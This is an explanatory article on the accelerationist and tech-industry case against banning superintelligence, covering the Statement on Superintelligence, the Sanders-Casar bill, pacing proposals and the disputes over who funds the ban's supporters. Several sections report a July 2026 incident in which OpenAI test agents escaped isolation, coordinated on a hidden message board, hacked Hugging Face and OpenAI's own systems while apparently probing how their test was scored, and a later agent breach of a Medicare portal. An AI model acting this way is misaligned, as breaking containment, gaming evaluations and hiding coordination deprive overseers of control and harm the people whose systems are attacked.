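# Accelerationist and tech-industry opposition to banning superintelligence

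## What the ban proposals say and who opposes them

Superintelligence is a still theoretical kind of artificial intelligence that would outperform every human at nearly every kind of mental work. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. A public campaign has called for a ban on building it since October 2025, and a bill to ban it has been before the US Congress since September 2026. Opponents of a ban include venture capitalists, AI company executives, Trump administration officials, some policy scholars, and accelerationists, who believe AI should advance as fast as possible and whose online movement is called e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism".

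People on both sides use the word "ban" loosely for three separate proposals. A ban in the strict sense would prohibit superintelligence itself. A pause would halt advanced AI development until rules exist. Pacing would let development continue but slow the rate at which AI systems gain capabilities.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign opened with the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from new technology. In a single sentence, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement does not specify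 who would enforce the prohibition, who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would measure buy-in.

Both conditions have to hold. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus but not quite the one about the public, since people might refuse a machine that every expert thought safe.

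*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the current version of the Institute's launch release, lists an unusually mixed group of signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Institute's signature page gives a total of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

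The release also reported the campaign's own national poll, in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The 64 percent is the relevant figure for the Statement. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, overstated the result when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because he counted everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of the race, whatever else they may have answered.

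The Institute's open letter of March 2023 was broader. It called for an immediate halt of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi and signed the 2025 Statement, places it between those two in how much it asks for in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Statement is more prescriptive than a declaration of priorities, but it does not restrict ordinary AI development. On his reading, it would stop only projects with a substantial chance of directly causing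 superintelligence.

Supporters of a prohibition want to build tool AI instead of superintelligence, meaning systems that do a bounded task under human direction. A program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is a tool, while a system that picks its own research questions, runs the laboratory and designs its successor is not. When opponents point to the diseases that AI might cure, supporters answer that the cures will come from tools. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, wants people to build such tools rapidly and calls smarter-than-human machines "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous. Whether he is right depends on whether bounded systems can solve the hardest problems in medicine, which nobody has yet shown. The line between a tool and something more is also hard to draw in practice, because today's leading models are general-purpose, and the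 same model can draft a letter, repair software and plan an experiment.

### The Ban Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

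In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which they define partly by human performance and partly by the power to disempower humanity. The Statement's signatories, by contrast, left a way for their prohibition to end.

The bill would also cover systems well short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile analysis in the libertarian magazine Reason, points to a clause that would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,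 to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

The proposal pairs the permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before starting development and get its approval before any public release. The department, assisted by an advisory board of scientists, would monitor the most capable systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and, if necessary, the destruction of a superintelligence. Casar has stressed that the pause would not cover all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs he hopes for.

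Individuals who violate the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action that forces it to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. According to Reason, the criminal provisions would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to keep anyone else from building it.

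In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors defended the pause by citing AI companies' past promises. Meta and OpenAI had each promised to stop development if a system became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors also cited a July 2026 incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

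The bill has little chance in its present form. Republicans control Congress, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. But the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach". In November Casar was already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support that bill.

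### Pacing

The proposals for pacing come from inside the industry. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many in the laboratories think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

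In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi, who endorses the letter, notes that the signatories asked for mechanisms for future coordination, not for any change of pace now. Critics and admirers alike still often describe it as a call to slow AI down. OpenAI also supported the letter, saying that AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

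Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and if left unchecked, this could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Second, the Hugging Face attack made him worry that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

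His plan has three parts. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law or other rules stood in the way. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified.

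Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that researchers can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

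Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also opposes a ban. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build the technology safely. The same essay outlines legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He thus rejects the pause in the Ban Act but accepts a legal restraint on a capability that the Act includes among its precursor traits. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this far too little. He objects that Anthropic is itself racing toward superintelligence in order to set a good example on the way, which encourages others to race.

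### One objection, three targets

Opponents often treat these proposals as one. When the Statement appeared, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, though its signatories had not asked to halt existing systems. The 2023 letter partly explains this. thezvi, who welcomed that letter at the time and now regrets it, complains that people have used it ever since to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must want an immediate pause.

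The confusion matters because an argument can be strong against one proposal and nearly irrelevant to another. The argument that China will carry on if America stops is strong against the Ban Act, because the pause would bind American companies as soon as the law took effect, while the government would only be obliged to pursue international agreements. Casar has acknowledged that people in the industry make this argument. It is weaker against the Statement, because the signatories name no country and many of them want a treaty. Amodei designed his plan partly to avoid this objection. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would keep restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China and protect American models better against theft, so that the US would not lose its lead in a slowdown.

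Someone who believes superintelligence is a distant fantasy has good reason to think the Statement pointless, but it is difficult to see how banning something nobody can build could do harm. thezvi makes this point against the Statement's loudest critics, many of whom do not expect superintelligence in the next few years. The Ban Act's pause, however, would stop advanced development now, and its precursor clause may cover systems already in use, so a sceptic could still object to both.

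Supporters of regulation face the charge of regulatory capture, that large firms want rules that shut out smaller rivals. The charge is somewhat plausible against Amodei, whose company would help set the common standards, but it is an odd one to bring against a bill that threatens to dissolve that company.

### The opponents

The most enthusiastic opponents are the accelerationists of e/acc, a movement that emerged on social media in 2022. They treat technological growth as good in itself and attempts to restrain it as the greater danger. They made "doomer" a common insult for people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction or escape human control.

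Venture capital firms supply the money for the opposition and much of its public argument. The most prominent is Andreessen Horowitz, a Californian firm with large investments in AI start-ups. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023 arguing that slowing AI would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented.

Some of the same people moved into government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and he has accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get regulation that suits it. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the White House. Trump treats AI as a race with China that the US is winning and must keep winning.

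Dean Ball, a policy scholar who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, called the Statement counterproductive. He thinks that preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with powers more frightening than superintelligence itself. He prefers practical, incremental work to improve the outcome.

The sceptics do not expect superintelligence soon, if at all, and not all of them side with the industry. Axios describes critics who regard doomerism as more hype for AI companies and would rather society deal with the technology's effects on ordinary people. These critics may well want stricter rules on AI than Sacks would accept. Libertarians such as the writers at Reason dislike the criminal penalties and the new department, whatever they think of the technology.

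These people hold different positions. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", but Krishnan, who served under him, did not believe that even human-level AI was close. Amodei and Sacks both reject a ban, but Sacks regards Amodei's caution as a commercial tactic. Ball is further from the accelerationists than his criticism of the Statement might suggest. He told its defenders that he objected to the condition that superintelligence wait until someone proves it safe, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under that rule. He said he would have kept silent if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, because he had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

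## The charge of doomerism: attacks on the motives and funding of ban supporters

Many opponents of a ban criticize its supporters before they discuss superintelligence itself. They argue, roughly, that Americans distrust AI because a few very rich donors with an unusual shared ideology have spent heavily on warnings that AI may destroy humanity, and that the government therefore need not take this distrust seriously. Even if everything they say about the donors is true, it doesn't show whether a superintelligence would escape human control.

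The ideology is effective altruism, a movement that philosophers at Oxford started in the 2000s. Its members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some of them think preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else, because so many people could live in the future, and they see AI as one of the main threats. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration attacked the movement by name. The Defense Department's official accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. According to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), White House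 officials accused the movement in a memo of preferring "shrimp over families", mocking members who worry about the suffering of farmed animals.

The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, replied that he had at first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He cited an estimate that donations through one of the movement's charity evaluators will save more than 340,000 lives. That answers the insult about families well enough, but neither it nor the shrimp has any bearing on the danger of AI. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a Hindustan Times editorial that is itself wary of the movement, says critics of doomerism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", attacking the person instead of the argument.

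### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave the charge its best-known form in November 2025, when he claimed on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. By her count, they have together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. She calls Moskovitz's organisation, then named Open Philanthropy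 and now Coefficient Giving, "by far" the largest donor.

The donors are real, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson defended the work to Roytburg without denying that it was funded. The amount is harder to confirm. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* lists $336 million in grants from Coefficient Giving to AI safety since 2014, out of more than $4 billion for all causes, and equates this with about 60 percent of the field's external funding. That would put the field's total external funding at about $560 million. The wiki is a secondary source, and a broader definition of existential risk might bring the total up to Weiss-Blatt's billion. Much of the money went to technical research on how to keep AI systems under control, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total cannot all have been spent on frightening the public.

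Later versions of the charge cited much larger sums. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post column that relies on a report from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. According to that report, a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy calls the column "deceptive even for them". The $5.9 billion almost certainly includes much spending unrelated to AI. It exceeds the total grants the wiki lists for Coefficient Giving across all causes, and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Khaleej Times that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI. The AI share may well grow, though. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported that Coefficient Giving was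 considering a $1 billion push on AI.

Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate is much weaker than his claim about donors. His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, against 39 percent in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a few foundations. The foundations also had not aimed most of their money at the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and safety advocates turned to social video only recently. One such group, ControlAI, drew barely 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026.

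If donors had bought American opinion, one would also expect Americans to repeat the donors' fears. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that Americans mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while extinction is the billionaires' concern.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most detailed case for the charge came ten months later. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for a few months at most after about three years at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the post within a day, and Sanders cited it the next morning in support of his bill. Others had given the same warning for years, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this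 one spread when theirs had not. Right-wing accounts on X offered an answer almost at once. DataRepublican recalls in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material* that they began to trace the money behind the people who shared the post and kept finding links to effective altruism.

The conservative columnist Erick Erickson gathered the findings in a column for Townhall. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The people behind the first three accounts to amplify him "run groups" that receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, and Moskovitz "led" Anthropic's first large funding round. The researcher Parker Thayer sampled 3,500 reposting accounts and found that 76 percent were foreign. Erickson concludes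 that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement that wants Anthropic regulated. At the end, he discloses that he asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to connect the findings, and that it wrote nearly all of the column.

Several of these links hold up. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, by the conservative commentator Alexander Muse, gives the times of the two publications as 7:46 and 8:04 p.m., so someone must have briefed the newspaper beforehand. Muse names the three early amplifiers as Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project. For 2025 he lists recommended grants from Tallinn's fund of $516,000 to Encode AI and more than $2 million to the AI Futures Project. For Wildeford he lists $1.635 million to the AI Policy *Institute*, without explaining how it relates to the Network.

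Erickson gets other details wrong. Only Kokotajlo runs his group; Calvin is a general counsel and Wildeford a head of policy. Muse and itbb, in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, both report that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021 and that Moskovitz only took part. This correction doesn't help Coxon's defenders, because it makes Tallinn both the early investor and the funder of the people who amplified the post. Erickson also writes that Moskovitz alone has spent more than $1 billion on safety *advocacy*, whereas Weiss-Blatt attributes about that much to several donors for study and mitigation together. He says Sanders introduced his bill "within days" of the post, but Sanders and Casar had announced it five days earlier. The foreign accounts could be explained by Coxon being British and X having users all over the world.

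The evidence for the scholarship is weaker. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, puts its value at $20,159, a figure from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and adds that the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Goertzel, an AI researcher who is critical of the warnings, thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but believes Coxon was an effective altruist before he trained a model and went into the labs to change them from within.

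Sacks went further on the All-In podcast, suggesting that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Muse sympathises with Sacks but does not go that far. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and that a fellowship and a scholarship "fit either story".

Coxon's history fits poorly with Sacks's story that he was planted to raise the alarm, since he spent years on the work he was supposed to denounce. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, so Goertzel is right that the worry came before the job. But a former colleague at OpenAI remembered a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety, and Coxon kept working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, after a friend urged him to give it up because it might be dangerous.

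The critics have a better case on coordination. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, Coxon answered "Not at all". Yet he told his profiler that he had decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, some of whom quickly amplified him. The two answers are compatible only if he thought Baier was asking about the decision to leave. Sympathetic people seem to have known the post was coming and been ready to share it, as most campaigners would be with a useful announcement.

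Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) raises a different suspicion, that talk of doom is marketing for AI companies. Coxon replied in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The Townhall article also raises most of the questions about his backers, but acknowledges that neither these questions nor the marketing theory "necessarily disproves Coxon's claims".

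By October, student journalists at Stanford had extended the theory to the whole summer. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* describes a premeditated effort that included the employees' letter on pacing, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence consists of old forum accounts, former employers, grants, a marriage, a shared flat and an ex-girlfriend. Many of these connections are probably real. But for years the few people who worried about superintelligence mostly knew one another, and effective altruists were among the few who funded work on it, so the same connections would exist whether or not anybody had planned anything. The article also acknowledges that the slowdown it opposes might reduce existential risk.

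Critics have a better target in what Coxon disclosed. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet". Sacks pointed out that he had revealed no hidden document or concealed incident, only a forecast of what competition might drive companies to do. Coxon largely agrees. He rejects the label of whistleblower and says he was repeating in public what researchers say in private. His post is therefore testimony about his colleagues' beliefs, and a colleague soon confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

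Hubinger's support does not depend on Tallinn's grants to the three amplifiers. Whether he and Coxon are right is a separate question. The best challenge to their authority concerns their expertise, which, unlike a list of grants, affects how much weight their testimony deserves. According to an essay in Prospect, journalists hardly examined where such estimates come from and assumed that the people who make a technology must understand its future best. Skill at training models does not by itself make anyone an authority on the fate of humanity.

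### Serving China

Trump has called the risk from AI a hoax and alleged a conspiracy against data centres that he says helps only China. Months earlier, others had made a similar accusation against Sanders over a livestream he hosted in the spring of 2026 on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. His guests were two American safety advocates and two Chinese experts, one from Tsinghua University and one from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Nathan Leamer, who heads the industry-backed group Build American AI, posted that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" join his "anti innovation party". Leamer also shared other people's posts accusing Sanders of catering to the Chinese Communist Party or endorsing "America's surrender to China".

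The journalist Robert Wright collected these posts in Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, and called them groundless insinuations that supporters of AI regulation were aiding an enemy. The posts he quotes are about Sanders. One of the two Americans beside Sanders was Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and the podcast host Liron Shapira, summarising Wright's piece, adds the AI researcher David Krueger to the list of people smeared as China's stooges. Tegmark and Krueger seem to have been attacked mainly because of the people they associated with. Tegmark's answer, given earlier on Wright's podcast, was that American companies have found saying "But China!" the easiest way to avoid regulation.

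Leamer's side can fairly reply that Tsinghua is a state university in a one-party state, but that objection would rule out talking to almost any Chinese scientist. They can also fairly say that an American slowdown might help China whatever Sanders intends, but that is a claim about consequences, which they can argue without accusing anyone of disloyalty. Evidence that the warnings serve Beijing's purposes is also hard to find. In September 2026 China dismissed the warnings of American AI executives as "fearmongering", according to Hindustan Times. A government might well refuse to slow down while hoping that its rival does, but it would have less reason to ridicule a message it wanted Americans to believe.

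The accusation also conflicts with the one about donors. New York Post columnist Lydia Moynihan described a strange coalition of "Socialists, Hollywood unions, Jan. 6 organizers and Chinese government officials" trying to slow American AI. If the coalition is that wide, a handful of effective altruists cannot be running all of it. On the day of the livestream, Tegmark also appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, who sometimes plays a song called "Take Down the CCP" before commercial breaks.

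### What a funder's interest proves

A stake in the outcome is a good reason to check someone's claim, especially when outsiders have to take that person's word for it. Readers of safety ratings, for instance, ought to know who pays for them. itbb gives the example of SaferAI, which rates the safety practices of AI companies. Tallinn is its primary funder, an Anthropic researcher advises on its methods, and it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. itbb grants, however, that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly.

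A claimant's interest matters much less when people can check the claim in some other way. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and a suspicious reader may discount its account of why the agents behaved as they did. But OpenAI admitted, against its own commercial interest, that its agents had carried out the attack. Adelstein similarly argues that a risk does not become smaller because billionaires believe in it.

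The same objection applies to investors who oppose a ban. Sacks kept investments in the fields where he was making policy, according to the New York Times report that Gizmodo discusses. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, which has invested in OpenAI, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that opposes restrictive AI rules, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit theirs as well as Coxon's. Wright also argues from motive. He explains Leamer's posts by naming the backers of Leamer's group and hoping that "the job pays well", which suggests why Leamer might say such things but doesn't show whether they are true.

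It is not clear whether a ban would serve the safety donors' financial interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn own stakes in a company that the Ban Act could dissolve, and Stan reports that the next wave of safety money, perhaps $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post by an effective altruist on the movement's own forum, predicts that donors who have grown rich from Anthropic will support research compatible with its continued operation, and that organisations which want it slowed or stopped will get little. The post acknowledges that Anthropic's employees hold diverse views and that some may fund the company's critics. If the prediction is right, though, this money is least likely to reach those who want an outright ban. Erickson would answer that Anthropic's investors want rules that only Anthropic can afford, but that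 is a charge of regulatory capture, which has to be judged by the rules themselves.

A narrower complaint still holds. When three organisations praise the same post within fifteen minutes and the same fund has supported at least two of them, they are not three independent voices. Money can also buy an audience. One paid YouTube collaboration brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, about 200 times what its own channel got in two years. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 super PACs on the safety side had become a major source of funding in the midterm elections. Weiss-Blatt calls the whole ecosystem "top down". Adelstein finds it fragmented, and notes that the hundreds of groups on her map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a common donor can make groups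 sound alike without instructing them.

The signatories of the Statement are harder to explain in this way. They include five Nobel laureates, by the Center for AI Safety's count, as well as Bannon, Susan Rice and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and few of them needed a grant or an introduction from Moskovitz. A donor can pay for the website and the publicity, and signing one sentence takes little effort, so the list does not measure how strongly anyone feels. But it shows that people with no common funder were willing to endorse a prohibition. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that polls in autumn 2026 showed wide public wariness of AI, though voters did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes.

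## The claim that superintelligence is too remote to need a ban

Opponents who set motives aside often argue that nobody has built a superintelligence and nobody knows when anyone will, so Congress would be outlawing something out of science fiction. Many people who dislike the AI industry agree. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) treats superintelligence as Silicon Valley "speculative hype" on which SpaceX built much of its pitch to investors. Maréchal thinks the real danger is the billionaires who believe in it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says "there is no risk superintelligence is coming".

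Some of this scepticism is about something beyond what campaigners want to ban. Maréchal describes a class of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent" beings. The Statement's signatories don't mention consciousness or omniscience, and a machine could meet their definition even if there were much it didn't know.

The claim that superintelligence is remote is also separate from the claim that it is harmless. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview by Mounk, the Stanford lecturer and entrepreneur says extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, though he has argued that something like human-level AI may already exist. Kaplan could be right about the risk even if superintelligence were two years away.

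### Sacks's predictions, a year on

David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, made the case in a long post on X in August 2025. He wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong," and listed the ways events had contradicted them (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*).

Sacks began with the rapid takeoff, in which one leading model starts improving itself and soon leaves every rival, and humanity, far behind. This had not happened when he wrote, and it has not happened since. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into a single index, reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. But Sacks declared the doomers wrong only four months after the best-known takeoff scenario, *AI 2027*, came out, and before its forecast fell due. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, with median estimates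 somewhat later.

His claim about competition has held up better. Sacks wrote that the top models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept overtaking one another. In early September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model had pulled ahead. Sacks concluded that rivalry would prevent an "Orwellian" future in which one model or faction rules. Rivalry among nearly equal companies does make a monopoly less likely, but it also makes a reckless race more likely. According to the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it leaves the companies nearest to automating their own research feeling trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

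Sacks was also confident that people would keep directing the work. He wrote that models "must be heavily prompted, the output must be verified", and that they were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the hardest case for this prediction. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that should have kept them isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do unaided, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, adds that the agents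 also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

Mounk says the agents escaped to look for solutions and hints that would help them do well on the test, while METR thought they were mostly trying to work out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. Either way, people set the task and the agents chose the means, so Sacks could still say that the models did not invent their own objective. But he also describes a person prompting, checking and prompting again, which does not fit this case, because the operator learned of its agents' attack from the victim.

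The swarm's escape is strong evidence that companies don't have their systems under control, but only weak evidence that superintelligence is near. It shows that the enclosure was badly built and that the agents can cooperate and hack, which are dangerous abilities but a small part of what people can do. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes a later breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal, as proof that the real danger is "a mundane one", and blames the laboratories' fixation on a coming machine god for making it worse.

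On jobs, Sacks called apocalyptic predictions "as overhyped as AGI itself". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Lichtenberg was doubtful at the time, citing a survey that found a 140 percent jump in layoffs in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". In their August 2026 update on AI and employment, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, so Sacks was right about the workforce as a whole. But they also found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

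Most of his post was a fair description of AI in 2025, and much of it still fits. But he was describing the period before superintelligence, writing that the situation was "Goldilocks" "right now", and the doomers did not claim that this period would look apocalyptic. His observations are compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2028, in 2060, or never.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, bases his argument on the nature of intelligence, so it does not depend on how this year's models perform. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks staged debates reward one-liners, but he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous".

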